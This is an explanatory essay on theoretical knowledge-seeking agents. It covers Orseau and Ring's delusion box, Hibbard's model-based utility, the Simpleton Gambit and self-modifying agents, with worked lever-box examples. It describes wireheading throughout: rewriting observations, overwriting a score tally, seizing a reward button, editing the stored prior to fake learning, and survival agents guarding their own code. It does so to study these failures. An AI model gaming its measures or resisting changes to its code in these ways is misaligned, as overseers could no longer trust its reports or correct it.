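# Could a knowledge-seeking agent fake its own learning by altering its predictor, prior or memory?

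## What is a knowledge-seeking agent, and what changes when it is part of its world?

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical model of an artificial agent whose only goal is to gain information about its environment. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau, then at AgroParisTech in Paris, began developing the idea with Mark Ring in 2011 and worked it out in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* the same year. The best-known theoretical agent of the time maximised reward, so a "teacher" had to define its task by handing out rewards. Orseau's agent needs no teacher or rewards and tries to explore its whole world as well as possible.

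A second argument for the model came in 2011, when Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compared it with agents that pursue reward, a fixed goal or correct prediction. They gave all the agents the means to replace their own observations with made-up ones, and argued that every agent except the knowledge-seeker would come to rely on the made-up ones. Orseau later told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". An agent that plants something in its surroundings already knows what it planted, so it learns nothing by finding it there.

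That argument assumes that the agent itself doesn't change. This is true in the usual mathematics, because the agent is outside the world it studies. But a program running on a real computer is part of that world, as are its beliefs, its records and the code that turns records into beliefs, and it might be able to change any of them. We need to define exactly what the agent is and what it counts as learning before we can say whether it could fake its learning by altering itself.

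### Programs as hypotheses

At each step, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation. The history, written h, is the sequence of all actions and observations so far.

The agent does not know how its environment works, so it considers many hypotheses, each of which is a computer program in this model. A program q takes a sequence of actions as input and prints a sequence of observations. It is consistent with h if, given the actions in h, it prints exactly the observations in h. Before its first action, the agent assigns each program a prior probability ρ(q). Orseau based his agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical reward-seeker, whose hypotheses are all the computable environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI's prior makes simpler environments exponentially more likely. A program q that is |q| bits long gets the weight 2^(−|q|), so each extra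 bit halves the weight.

Four programs are enough to show the arithmetic. Imagine a box with a left lever, a right lever and a lamp, and an agent that considers only these possibilities:

| Program | Rule | Prior | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | the lamp never lights | 1/2 | dark | dark |
| q2 | only the left lever lights it | 1/4 | light | dark |
| q3 | only the right lever lights it | 1/8 | dark | light |
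| q4 | either lever lights it | 1/8 | light | light |

The agent presses the left lever and the lamp lights. Programs q1 and q3 would have printed "dark", so the observation rules them out. The survivors, q2 and q4, had prior probabilities of 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 3/8. This sum is the history probability:

ρ(h) = the sum of ρ(q) over all programs q consistent with h.

It is the probability that the agent, before starting, would have given to seeing the lamp turn on after pressing left. It is also the share of the agent's original belief that remains.

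Dividing each survivor's prior by 3/8 gives its posterior, the probability after the evidence, which is 2/3 for q2 and 1/3 for q4. The predictor is the part of the agent that turns the prior and history into probabilities for the next observation. Here it gives a one-in-three chance that the right lever will light the lamp, since it does so only under q4. AIXI learns in the same way. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as eliminating Turing machines, the formal counterpart of programs, once they become inconsistent with the history.

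### The agent of 2011

Every agent in Ring and Orseau's comparison chooses actions by the same recipe. For each possible action it considers each observation that might follow, weights it by the predictor's probability, assumes that it will go on choosing its best action afterwards, and adds up the utility of the histories that result. The agents differ in the utility function and in a horizon function that fixes which future moments count. A reward-seeker's utility is the reward in its latest observation. The knowledge-seeker's is

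u(h) = −ρ(h),

and it counts at only one moment, a fixed number of steps m ahead.

A knowledge-seeking agent tries to make its own history improbable because doing so eliminates environments. The value ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the programs consistent with the history h, so if programs always print definite observations, ρ(h) can fall only when some of them are ruled out. The drop equals the prior weight of the programs ruled out, so ruling out q1 alone lowers ρ(h) by as much as ruling out all the other three.

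Suppose that m is a single step and the agent has not yet touched the box. The left lever will light the lamp with probability 3/8, leaving ρ(h) = 3/8, or leave it dark with probability 5/8, leaving ρ(h) = 5/8. Its expected utility is −(3/8 × 3/8 + 5/8 × 5/8), about −0.53. For the right lever it is −(1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4), about −0.63. So the agent presses the left lever, whose result is harder to predict because its two outcomes are closer to equally likely. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a survey of this family of agents by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, lists it as the "Square" knowledge-seeking agent because of the squares in these sums. The survey also lists a "Shannon" version, whose utility is −log ρ(h).

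With m set to two steps, the agent can press both levers, in either order, which leaves one program. If that program is q4, ρ(h) ends at 1/8. ρ(h) can't fall below the true program's prior, because the observations never rule that program out. An agent of this kind therefore has a limited amount to learn, fixed by the prior before it begins.

A knowledge-seeking agent differs from AIXI most clearly in when it stops exploring. AIXI explores as long as it expects exploration to increase its reward, and *From AGI to ASI* points out that it naturally stops once it is certain enough about its environment. A reward-seeker must always weigh using what it knows against finding out more. Orseau told Muehlhauser that a knowledge-seeker does not face this dilemma, because exploring is its whole goal.

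### Information gain and the agent of 2013

The formula −ρ(h) suits a world without chance. If a third lever lit the lamp on the toss of a fair coin, whichever of the four programs were true, the 2011 agent would prefer pressing it (expected utility −0.5) to pressing either of the others, though it would learn nothing. With chance involved, a history can be improbable without any hypothesis having failed. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore defined a new agent that directly scores the change in its beliefs.

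To make room for chance, let each hypothesis q supply probabilities for observations where before it printed definite ones, and write q(h) for the probability that it gives to the observations in h, taking the actions as fixed. The history probability becomes a weighted average, the sum of ρ(q) × q(h) over all hypotheses, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

ρ(q | h) = ρ(q) × q(h) / ρ(h).

Few hypotheses now drop out altogether. Each observation moves weight towards the hypotheses that gave it higher probability. Aslanides and colleagues use this notation to separate the agent's uncertainty, which lies in the weights ρ(q | h), from the noise in the environment, which lies in the probabilities that a single hypothesis gives to observations. The 2011 formula does not separate the two.

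To measure a movement of weight one needs a distance between probability distributions, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions p and r,

KL(p ‖ r) = the sum over all outcomes x of p(x) × log₂ [p(x) / r(x)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. The information gain of an observation is the divergence of the posterior from the prior. When the left lever lights the lamp, the weights of q2 and q4 each grow by a factor of 8/3, so the gain is log₂(8/3), about 1.42 bits. The gain equals −log₂ ρ(h) whenever the hypotheses make definite predictions, as they do here. So in worlds without chance, the less probable a history is, the larger its information gain, which is why the 2011 formula works there.

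The 2013 agent, known as KL-KSA, picks the plan of action π with the highest expected information gain over the next m steps. For a given history h its formula is

V(π) = the sum over all hypotheses q of ρ(q | h) × KL(q ‖ ρ),

where the divergence compares two forecasts of the next m observations under plan π, the one that q makes alone and the one that the predictor makes by blending all the hypotheses. The formula rewards plans about whose results the agent's live hypotheses disagree. If they all expect the same thing, as with the coin lever, every forecast equals the blend and the value is zero. A trap in which every action brings the same observation also scores nothing, though an agent could predict it perfectly. For the other levers the formula gives 0.95 bits for left and 0.81 for right, and the agent presses left, as its predecessor did.

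Aslanides and colleagues instead define the utility as the fall in the entropy of the weights, where entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The four priors have an entropy of 1.75 bits. If the left lever lights the lamp, 0.92 bits remain, a fall of 0.83, whereas the divergence for the same event was 1.42. If the lamp stays dark, the entropy falls by 1.03 bits and the divergence is only 0.68. Averaged over both outcomes using the agent's own probabilities, each measure comes to 0.95, so an agent that plans by its expectations will choose the same lever on either definition. After the event, the two measures can differ widely. The entropy can rise if an observation leaves the agent less sure than it was, but the divergence is never negative, whatever changed the beliefs.

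Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's definition works for any countable set of hypotheses and any prior, and they proved that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. Their agent is an ideal that need not be computable. Ring and Orseau also allow incomputable agents, arguing that only these can be sure of finding the best strategy.

### An agent inside its environment

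None of these formulas places the agent inside its environment. Its prior is a function, its history is a string of symbols and its predictor is a sum, and nothing that happens in the environment can alter them. Orseau calls this setup dualist because the process that chooses the agent's actions lies outside the environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when theorists drop this assumption, explains it by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen and works the controller, he can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain because it is not in the game. Emmy plays real life, and she is part of the environment she is trying to influence. An embedded agent such as Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her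 environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

Each of these facts causes a problem for the lever-box model. An agent smaller than its world cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, so the true program may be missing from its list. Every program on the list might then eventually fail, and ρ(h) would lose its positive lower bound. AIXI is an extreme case because it considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so no environment it considers can contain it.

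A dualist agent, one modelled as outside its environment, can still foresee that a falling anvil will crush its robot body and leave it unable to see or act, as long as the body counts as part of the environment and the "brain" does not. Orseau told Muehlhauser that one can keep this framework while the skull is unbreakable and nothing such as heat, drugs or magnetic fields reaches what is inside. Once something does, the agent may compute differently from how it assumes it will. This condition is hard for a machine to meet because source code is easier to tamper with than a brain, and Orseau expects advanced agents to face many attempts at tampering.

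A knowledge-seeking agent's learning is calculated from its predictor, prior and memory. In an embedded agent, all three are physical things that could be altered.

- The predictor is code. It runs the hypotheses, compares them with the record and blends their forecasts. A change to a few lines could make it ignore q3, or give even odds to every observation.
- The prior is a set of stored numbers, or a rule for generating them. The formulas treat it as fixed before the first action, but on a disk it is a file like any other.
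- The memory holds the history. The mathematical agent has h itself, while the embedded one has a stored copy of h, and a copy can lose entries or acquire false ones. Erase "left, light" and all four programs are live again.

The alteration may come from the agent's own actions or from outside, and it need not be an attack. *Embedded Agency* treats the ability to improve itself as an ordinary feature of an agent made of parts, and an agent that could never replace a slow or faulty predictor would be bad at learning about its world.

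### False inputs, a falsified score and belief tampering

Researchers use "wireheading" to mean raising a measured score by interfering with how it is produced, without doing what it was meant to measure. Muehlhauser traces the comparison with brain stimulation to a 1954 experiment in which rats controlled the stimulation of their own reward circuitry. For a knowledge-seeker, the word covers several failures that have different causes and may have different cures, three of which can be illustrated with the lever box.

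An agent can falsify its own inputs. Suppose it tapes a small light over its camera, so that the lamp seems to come on at every press. The history still correctly records what the camera delivered, and the prior and predictor are unchanged, but the observations no longer give information about the lamp. Ring and Orseau's delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it, is the general form of this failure.

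*A falsified score.* Suppose the computer running the agent also keeps a tally of the bits it has gained, and the agent writes a million into the tally. Its camera, history and beliefs are unaffected, and only the number is wrong. *Embedded Agency* gives a similar example with AIXI, a reward-seeker. AIXI's programmers press a button whenever it does something they like, and its best strategy is to take control of the button. A knowledge-seeker built to maximize the tally would also have reason to overwrite it. One that follows the formulas above computes a plan's utility from the histories it expects the plan to produce, not from the tally, so it gains nothing by overwriting the tally.

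*Belief tampering.* This time the agent edits the file that holds its prior and leaves the camera and tally alone. It has pressed left and seen the light, so ρ(h) is 3/8. It changes the stored priors of q2 and q4 to 1/100 each and gives the remaining 98/100 to q1. Recomputed from the new file, ρ(h) is 1/50, far below 1/8, the lowest value that honest lever-pressing could reach. By the formula −ρ(h), the agent now knows nearly everything there is to know, but it has learned nothing about the lamp and has begun to treat q2 and q4 as equally likely for no reason. Every observation in its record is genuine, and anyone who checked the calculation would find it correct.

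Belief tampering can make the score wrong, as falsifying the score does, but it also affects how the agent plans and explores, because the agent then relies on the altered beliefs. An agent that has only overwritten its tally still predicts the lamp as well as before. Belief tampering is any change to the predictor, prior or memory that doesn't come from learning from evidence, whatever the motive or result. It includes a collision that wipes half the record, and also a programmer's repair of a faulty predictor, which can leave the agent knowing more.

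Ring and Orseau's case for the knowledge-seeking agent deals mainly with false inputs. They also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's program, although in their model an infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs the resulting program. Orseau argued that the agent is immune because it already knows what it would plant. That argument concerns the observations an agent might receive, and it does not obviously extend to the prior and code used to interpret them. It is still unclear whether a knowledge-seeking agent able to change its predictor, prior or memory would ever count such a change as information gained, and so choose to make it. In the lever box, editing the prior looked like a success only because the edited prior was also used to measure the result; measured with the original prior, ρ(h) is still 3/8.

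## Why were knowledge-seeking agents said to be immune to false inputs?

Ring and Orseau worried that an intelligent agent will probably find some way to score highly that its designers did not intend. For example, a robot that earns points for moving forward without hitting anything will soon learn to drive in circles. They thought such shortcuts were especially likely to involve the agent's own inputs, because an agent in the real world has a lot of control over whatever is close to it.

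### The delusion box

To model the shortcut, they divided the world in two. The inner environment is the world proper, such as the lever box and its lamp. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. Every action now has two components: an ordinary action, such as pressing a lever, and a program d, which the delusion box runs on whatever observation comes out of the inner environment. If the inner environment produces o′, the agent sees

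o = d(o′).

At first d passes everything on unchanged. At any step the agent can replace d with a different program, for example one that outputs "light" whatever the lamp does. The inner environment has no access to d, so it does not react to the agent's choice of program.

The agent does not know at the start that it has such a box, and has to discover that part of its action rewrites what it sees. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough for P, the probability it assigns to the box existing, to be as high as their arguments need.

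### Three agents that would use it

A reward-seeking agent can program the box to replace the reward in each observation with 1, the highest possible. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it ignores it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1, even if the agent then earns nothing in worlds without a box. Ignoring the box is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if worlds without a box always pay the full reward. So the agent will start using the box, at the latest, when

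P > P × r̄ + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. At P = 0.6 the bounds are 0.6 for using the box and 0.7 for ignoring it, and at P = 0.7 they are 0.7 and 0.65. An agent that already does well needs a higher P to switch, and with r̄ at 0.9 the threshold rises to about 0.91. Both bounds assume the worst case for the box, so a real reward-seeker would probably switch at a lower P. Only an agent that already expected the full reward every time would have no reason to switch.

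A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with every step it takes. Suppose the shortest series of observations that counts as success takes 3 steps, but reaching the goal for real takes 10. Faking the series is worth at least P × 2^(−3), and the real route is worth at most 2^(−10), so the agent will fake it if P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128. The agent stops preferring the box only if the real route is as short as the fake one.

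The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining prior weight, so the agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it learns to predict a world q with prior weight ρ(q). If worlds with a delusion box have a combined prior of 1/8, the agent needs about three errors to become convinced that there is a box, but it could need hundreds to learn which of those worlds it is in. Once box worlds hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent can program the box to show the same thing forever and never make another error.

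Some of these agents lose more information than others when they use the box. The reward-seeker only has to overwrite its reward, so it still receives all its other input from the world. The goal-seeker and prediction-seeker have to replace their observations entirely, so they can't observe the world while they use it.

### Why a knowledge-seeker would not

The lever box can show why a delusion box is of little help to an agent that wants to minimise ρ(h). The agent gives half of its prior to worlds where the delusion box works, and half to worlds where the program part of the action does nothing. It divides each half between the four lamp programs in the same proportions as before, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which makes eight hypotheses. If the true hypothesis is q4, in which either lever lights the lamp, with a working delusion box, its prior is 1/16.

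1. The agent programs the box to show a picture of a tree, which no lamp could produce. The tree appears. All four worlds without a box fail, and ρ(h) falls from 1 to 1/2. The agent has learned something real, that it has a delusion box.
2. It programs the box to show a ship. In each of the four remaining worlds there is a box that runs whatever program the agent sends, so each predicts a ship. None fails, and ρ(h) stays at 1/2. The same is true of every later picture, however strange, because the program that made it is part of the agent's action and so part of the history.
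3. It sets the box to pass on observations unchanged and presses the left lever, then the right. The four worlds disagree about the lamp. After the first light ρ(h) is 3/16, and after the second it is 1/16.

An agent planning three steps ahead therefore gets −1/16 by testing the box once and pressing both levers, but only −1/2 by filling all three steps with pictures it has chosen. Ring and Orseau argued more generally that a program the agent sends to the box can't reduce ρ(h) below the total weight of the worlds that contain a box. The true world is only one of these, so its weight is smaller, and only information from the inner environment can lower ρ(h) further toward it. They concluded that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", and that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence.

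### How much the argument establishes

Ring and Orseau called their claims "statements" supported by "arguments", and gave proofs only where they could.

The statement about knowledge-seekers is also about an unusual agent. The "optimal" version of each agent already knows the true environment and uses this knowledge to predict the results of its actions, while ρ still supplies the utility. In the lever box, it would know from the beginning that both levers work. It would press them anyway because that makes the history improbable according to ρ, not because it needs to find out how the box works. So it plans with one distribution and measures its gain against another, its scoring prior.

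Ring and Orseau only say that they expect similar behaviour from the agent that has to learn. Orseau gave this some support in 2011 by proving that the knowledge-seeker is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning that in the long run it does as well by its own measure as if it had known the environment. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states the result for all deterministic computable environments, and a world with a delusion box that runs ordinary programs can be one of them. But an asymptotic result doesn't limit how long a learner might first spend in the box. The 2015 paper also warns that some versions of the agent can fail to seek knowledge, even in a world without chance, when the probabilities they give to the possible next observations add up to less than 1.

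A more direct argument applies to a learner that already knows it has a box. If d shows the same picture for two observations with probabilities p and q, they add (p + q)² to the sum that the learner wants to keep small, which is 2pq more than the p² + q² they would add if seen separately. Merging "light" and "dark" for the left lever raises the sum from 0.53 to 1, the worst possible value. So no program of this kind beats looking at the lamp directly. This argument covers only a single step, but it applies to the learner itself, which doesn't need to know which world is true.

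It also shows why the word "consistently" matters. The agent loses no information if the box's program never merges different observations. If it tells the box to swap "light" and "dark", it can swap them back in its own calculations, so it could use the box at every step and still learn everything about the lamp. It also has a good reason to use the box at least once, to find out whether it works. And an agent with nothing left to learn has no reason to avoid the box. In the lever box this happens after three steps, when every plan has the same value of −1/16. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties alphabetically, so whether this one then deludes itself would depend on the alphabetical order of its actions. They expected the real world to be complex enough that there would always be more to find out.

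This argument depends on two conditions. The history must include the program that the agent sent to the box, since an agent that had lost this record might mistake the ship for information about the world. ρ must also remain the same function, because the lower bound on ρ(h) comes from prior weights that no picture can change.

### A box that shows random pictures

The argument works because the agent decides what the box will show. In theory, this holds even if the agent uses a pseudo-random number generator, because it chose the generator and its starting value and, with unlimited computing power, can work out every digit in advance. A real agent might not be able to, and could then be surprised by the output of its own program.

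The result changes if the delusion box is connected to a source of real randomness, such as a Geiger counter. The table compares the value of several pictures with that of the two levers, for the 2011 agent and for the 2013 agent, KL-KSA. It assumes the agent already knows that it has a delusion box and is considering only the four original lamp programs.

| Next action | 2011 agent, expected −ρ(h) | 2013 agent, expected gain in bits |
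|---|---|---|
| Show a picture the agent chose | −1 | 0 |
| Press the right lever and look | −0.63 | 0.81 |
| Press the left lever and look | −0.53 | 0.95 |
| Show the result of a fair coin toss | −0.5 | 0 |
| Show one of 256 equally likely patterns | −0.004 | 0 |

For the 2011 agent, random patterns are the best thing to look at and a picture it has chosen is the worst. Each pattern has a probability of 1/256 whichever lamp program is true, so a single look divides ρ(h) by 256, while a lever press divides it by at most 4. The agent will therefore watch the patterns at every step and never touch the levers. ρ(h) also no longer has a positive lower bound, so it keeps falling for as long as the agent watches.

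This shows that the 2011 agent's immunity covers only false inputs that the agent can predict. It doesn't refute Ring and Orseau's statement, because their environments are programs that print definite observations. Aslanides and colleagues describe the agent's failure on unpredictable inputs as getting "hooked on noise". The agent gets trapped only if there are so many different random observations that each one is less probable than anything it expects to find by exploring. The Shannon version of the agent has the same weakness.

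Every picture in the table is worth nothing to the 2013 agent, as the coin lever was. Orseau and colleagues proved that this agent does not count noise as information. If it weren't sure whether the Geiger counter was fair, it would watch for a while to find out, and the patterns would lose their value as it became sure.

No delusion box can help this agent, because whatever the box shows is computed from the real observation, the agent's own program and perhaps some chance. An agent that looked at the lamp directly could run the same program and make the same random choices itself, so the picture can't contain any information about the lamp that the direct view lacks. This is called the data-processing inequality. It covers both chosen and random pictures, so it is a stronger defence than the one Ring and Orseau gave for the 2011 agent.

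The defence works only if the agent's hypotheses allow for chance. If they are all programs that predict definite observations, none of them describes a fair coin, and each toss rules out the programs that predicted the other side. If those programs hold about half of the remaining weight, as they would for an agent with no idea what comes next, the agent records a gain of about one bit per toss for as long as it keeps tossing. With such a class of hypotheses, the 2013 agent is just as attracted to noise as its predecessor. Orseau and colleagues avoided the problem by focusing on the class of all stochastic computable environments. An embedded agent has fewer hypotheses and may lack an accurate one for some sources of noise.

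### Experiments with noise

Orseau and colleagues tested their agent in various toy experiments and reported that it behaved as they expected. Aslanides and colleagues used AIXIjs, their open-source software for running agents of this family, to compare it with the two earlier versions. The agents moved around a maze of 10 by 10 tiles, one of which held a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75 at each time step an agent stood on it. The agents planned six steps ahead by sampling 600 possible futures. The experimenters scored knowledge-seekers by the share of the maze they explored and averaged the results of 50 runs.

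In one version, the agents knew the maze's layout and were unsure only about where the dispenser was, so they knew everything about the maze once they found it. After that, only the dispenser's random payouts were unpredictable. The 2011 agents, Square and Shannon, stayed at the dispenser to watch them. KL-KSA had nothing more to learn, so all its actions were equally good and it wandered at random. It explored slightly more of the maze than the others as a result, but this is hardly evidence of curiosity.

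The other version is a better test, because the agents had to learn the maze tile by tile. All three explored more, and KL-KSA beat the others by a considerable margin. In the run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, KL-KSA soon came across the dispenser, ignored it and had seen more than 90% of the maze by step 440. An AIXIjs demonstration of the noise trap has the same outcome. The Square and Shannon agents get stuck watching a tile that produces random observations, while KL-KSA explores as usual.

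These results support the claim about noise for small worlds where the agent's hypotheses match the kind of world it is in. They don't test the delusion box, because the agents in the maze could only move in four directions or stand still, and couldn't rewrite what they saw.

### Hibbard's alternative

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, did not dispute that knowledge-seekers would leave the box alone, but objected that their utility and horizon functions are "very specialized", whereas designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents with many different purposes. For example, building a knowledge-seeker does not show how to prevent self-delusion in a machine meant to look after crops.

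He proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first uses its history of actions and observations to find the single most probable program q₀ for its environment, where the program may include chance. It then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that program. The same history may be compatible with several sequences of hidden states z, so the agent averages over them:

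u(h) = the sum over all z of P(z | h, q₀) × u₀(h, z),

where u₀ is the utility the designer attaches to those states. Hibbard's own example is his dogs. When he can't see or hear them, he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content because of this belief and not because of anything he is observing. He can also watch a film without changing his mind about the real world, because he knows that it is a film.

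He worked through two small examples. In one, the environment has a true-or-false variable s, which is redrawn at random every four steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value of s. It can also switch on a delusion box, which lets it choose what it sees in place of s. If it keeps watching s, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average reward of 0.875. With the box on, it can't see s and has to guess, for an average of 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

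In the other example, the agent has to infer a variable it never sees from two others. The three run through a cycle of seven states, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. An agent that turned on the box could keep counting through the cycle, but it would miss the disturbances and its estimates would get worse. Hibbard proved that this agent will not choose the box either. Its goal is to be as sure as possible about the state of the world, which requires it to keep observing.

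Hibbard pointed out that this doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's results for the other agents, because those agents' utility functions use only observations, while his also use actions. The knowledge-seeker's −ρ(h) also depends on the whole history, including the programs the agent has sent to the box. In both designs, the agent discounts a faked observation because it knows it faked it.

Hibbard stated most of the proposal's limits himself. He gave two examples and no proof for a broad class of agents. The designer has to describe what the agent should care about, for instance "the variable that is not observed", before the agent has learned a model in which to find it. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching. The deterrent also disappears in a deterministic world, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and has no further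 use for observations. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard added that the model has to be accurate, though he thought an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

The 2012 paper also considers whether such an agent might rewrite its utility function so that it could benefit from the delusion box. Hibbard proved that it would not, provided that its environment can't read or change its program and that it only makes changes that are strict improvements by its current standards. He noticed that the proof might also seem to forbid the agent from improving its predictor, ρ. He answered that the agent can't judge a better predictor by looking ahead, because it would have to use its existing predictor to do so. It has to learn from its history instead, which the framework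 already allows. This answer doesn't cover changes to ρ that come from anything other than the history.

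## What did the first models of self-modifying knowledge-seekers show?

Hibbard's proof depended on a separation between the agent's program and its environment. Ring and Orseau had begun to remove that separation a year earlier, in two papers for the same conference. One introduced the delusion box. The other, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), let an agent rewrite its own code and let the environment read that code. It appears in the conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011).

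### An agent that outputs its own code

Orseau and Ring split the agent into a real part and a fictional part. The real part is its code, a text of limited length (they had tens of kilobytes in mind) that exists in the world and can therefore change. The fictional part is an executor, a machine outside the world that instantly finishes any computation, even an infinite one. At each step, the executor runs the code on the history, and the code outputs an ordinary action and the code to run at the next step. To stay unchanged, the agent outputs the same code again.

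A self-modifying agent can't assume it will choose its best action later, because it may be running different code by then. So Orseau and Ring's initial code works out which actions the agent would take under each code it could switch to, and scores the results with its current formula.

They argued that such an agent would never choose to make itself worse. A bad successor would take actions that score low under the agent's present formula, so the agent wouldn't pick it. And if a much simpler program did well, the agent could work out what that program would do and do the same without modifying itself.

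The argument fails if the environment can read the agent's code, because it can then respond to that code as well as to the agent's actions.

### The Simpleton Gambit

In Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit, a famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal forever, whichever you like. It will also leave you as intelligent as a stone, and there is a small chance that it will go wrong. In the formal version, the agent has to replace its code with a "simpleton" that outputs the same action forever. The environment can read the code, so the benefit can depend on whether the agent has made the change.

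They made the offer to the four agents from the delusion box argument and to a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 while it has its original code and 0 otherwise.

| Agent | What it receives as a simpleton | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The highest reward at every step | Accepts |
| Goal-seeking | A goal that it can't reach any other way | Accepts, for some goals |
| Prediction-seeking | Observations that are easy to predict | Accepts if it knows the true environment; unclear if it has to learn |
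| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that are highly complex | Accepts |
| Survival | Nothing that it could value | Refuses |

The reward-seeker accepts when it assigns more than 1/(2 − r̄) of its remaining belief to worlds where the offer is genuine, the same threshold as for the delusion box. The goal-seeker first tries everything else, and accepts once it assigns more than half of its remaining belief to worlds that require the change. The prediction-seeker has less reason to accept, because it makes only a limited number of errors anyway and may be predicting well without the change by the time it knows enough to believe the offer. The survival agent never accepts, since its utility drops to zero as soon as it changes.

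If the knowledge-seeker refuses to become a simpleton, its observations are very simple, and after a while they stop ruling out any more worlds. ρ(h) then levels off at the total weight of the worlds that look the same to an agent that doesn't change. If some of these worlds differ in what a simpleton would see, the only large gain left comes from becoming one, so the agent accepts.

Adding a screen to the lever box shows how strong the temptation can be. Suppose the agent has pressed both levers and found that q4 is true, so ρ(h) is 1/8 and it can learn nothing more from the levers. Half of that weight is on a world where the offer is a trick and the screen stays blank. The other half is spread evenly over sixteen worlds where the screen shows a simpleton one of sixteen symbols, a different one in each world. If the agent refuses, its utility stays at −1/8. If it accepts, ρ(h) falls to 1/16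 if the offer is a trick and to 1/256 if it is genuine, for an expected utility of about −0.03. The agent's utility rises even if the offer is a trick, because it learns that the offer was false.

The agent didn't fake its learning here, because the symbol on the screen is a fact about the world that the agent didn't put there. By the formula −ρ(h), the simpleton knows more than the agent it replaced. But it is odd to call this knowledge, because the simpleton has no hypotheses or predictor and only ever outputs one action, so it couldn't tell anyone which symbol it saw.

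That is possible because the score is calculated from things the simpleton doesn't need to have. Orseau and Ring put the definitions of ρ, the utility function and the horizon function in the executor, and gave the executor the history. An agent can rewrite its code to stop using ρ, but this doesn't change ρ.

Orseau and Ring drew a different lesson, that an environment that cannot alter an agent's code can still lead the agent to alter it, "even to the point of the agent's demise". They also found that the usual test of a learning agent stopped working. The test compares the learner's choices with those of an agent that knows the true environment and has the same history. A learner that becomes a simpleton on its first step passes, because the agent it is compared with must then be a simpleton too. They looked for a better test but found none without problems.

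### Equation (4)

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau went further and let the environment write to the agent's code. The agent's action now has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and a proposal for its next code. The observation is o = ⟨o″, c⟩, where o″ is what the agent sees and c is the code that will run next, which may differ from the code the agent proposed.

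The agent's initial code picks the action a with the highest value v, where

v(h, a) = the sum over all observations o = ⟨o″, c⟩ of ρ(o | ha) × [w(t, |h′|) × u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))], with h′ = hao.

This is equation (4) of their paper. Its terms work as follows:

- ρ(o | ha) is the predictor's probability for the observation o after history h and action a. Since o includes c, the agent is predicting its own next code as well as what it will see.
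- h′ is the history after adding that action and observation.
- u(h′) is the utility of the new history, which is −ρ(h′) for the knowledge-seeker.
- w(t, |h′|) is the horizon function, counted from the present time t.
- c(h′) is the action that the next code will choose. An ordinary planner would have its own best action here.
- v(h′, c(h′)) is the value of that action, calculated by the same formula with the same u, ρ and t.

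The environment returns the agent's next code, which picks the later actions, but the agent's current code evaluates the whole future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, call agents that plan this way "realistic" and prove that they make only harmless changes to themselves if their beliefs about what they will observe do not depend on those changes.

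Suppose, for example, that the right lever also triggers a circuit that replaces the agent's code with code that always presses right. If an agent that knows this and plans two steps ahead presses right first, the new code will waste the second press by repeating the first, so the expected utility is −0.63. If the agent presses left and then right, it sees what both levers do, and the expected utility is −0.34. It therefore plans to press left first. The agent protects its code only because it needs that code for the second press, and the plan still ends with the code's destruction. Ring and Orseau described the knowledge-seeker in such worlds as "somewhat more timorous" than before.

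### Knowledge and survival

The environment's ability to rewrite the agent matters most for agents that use the delusion box. Once a reward-seeker has set the box to show the highest reward forever, it can lose only the code that keeps the box set. Ring and Orseau considered a simple case in which the agent's code can only be the original or that of a simpleton that programs the box to output only 0. They argued that the optimal reward-seeker would then behave exactly like a survival agent.

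Survival agents may stop exploring. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, an action deletes the agent's program for one step, after which the environment restores it. Once the survival agent believes this strongly enough, it never tries the action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless. The prediction-seeker has a worse problem, because it has to replace its observations to predict them perfectly but needs the real ones to know what threatens its code.

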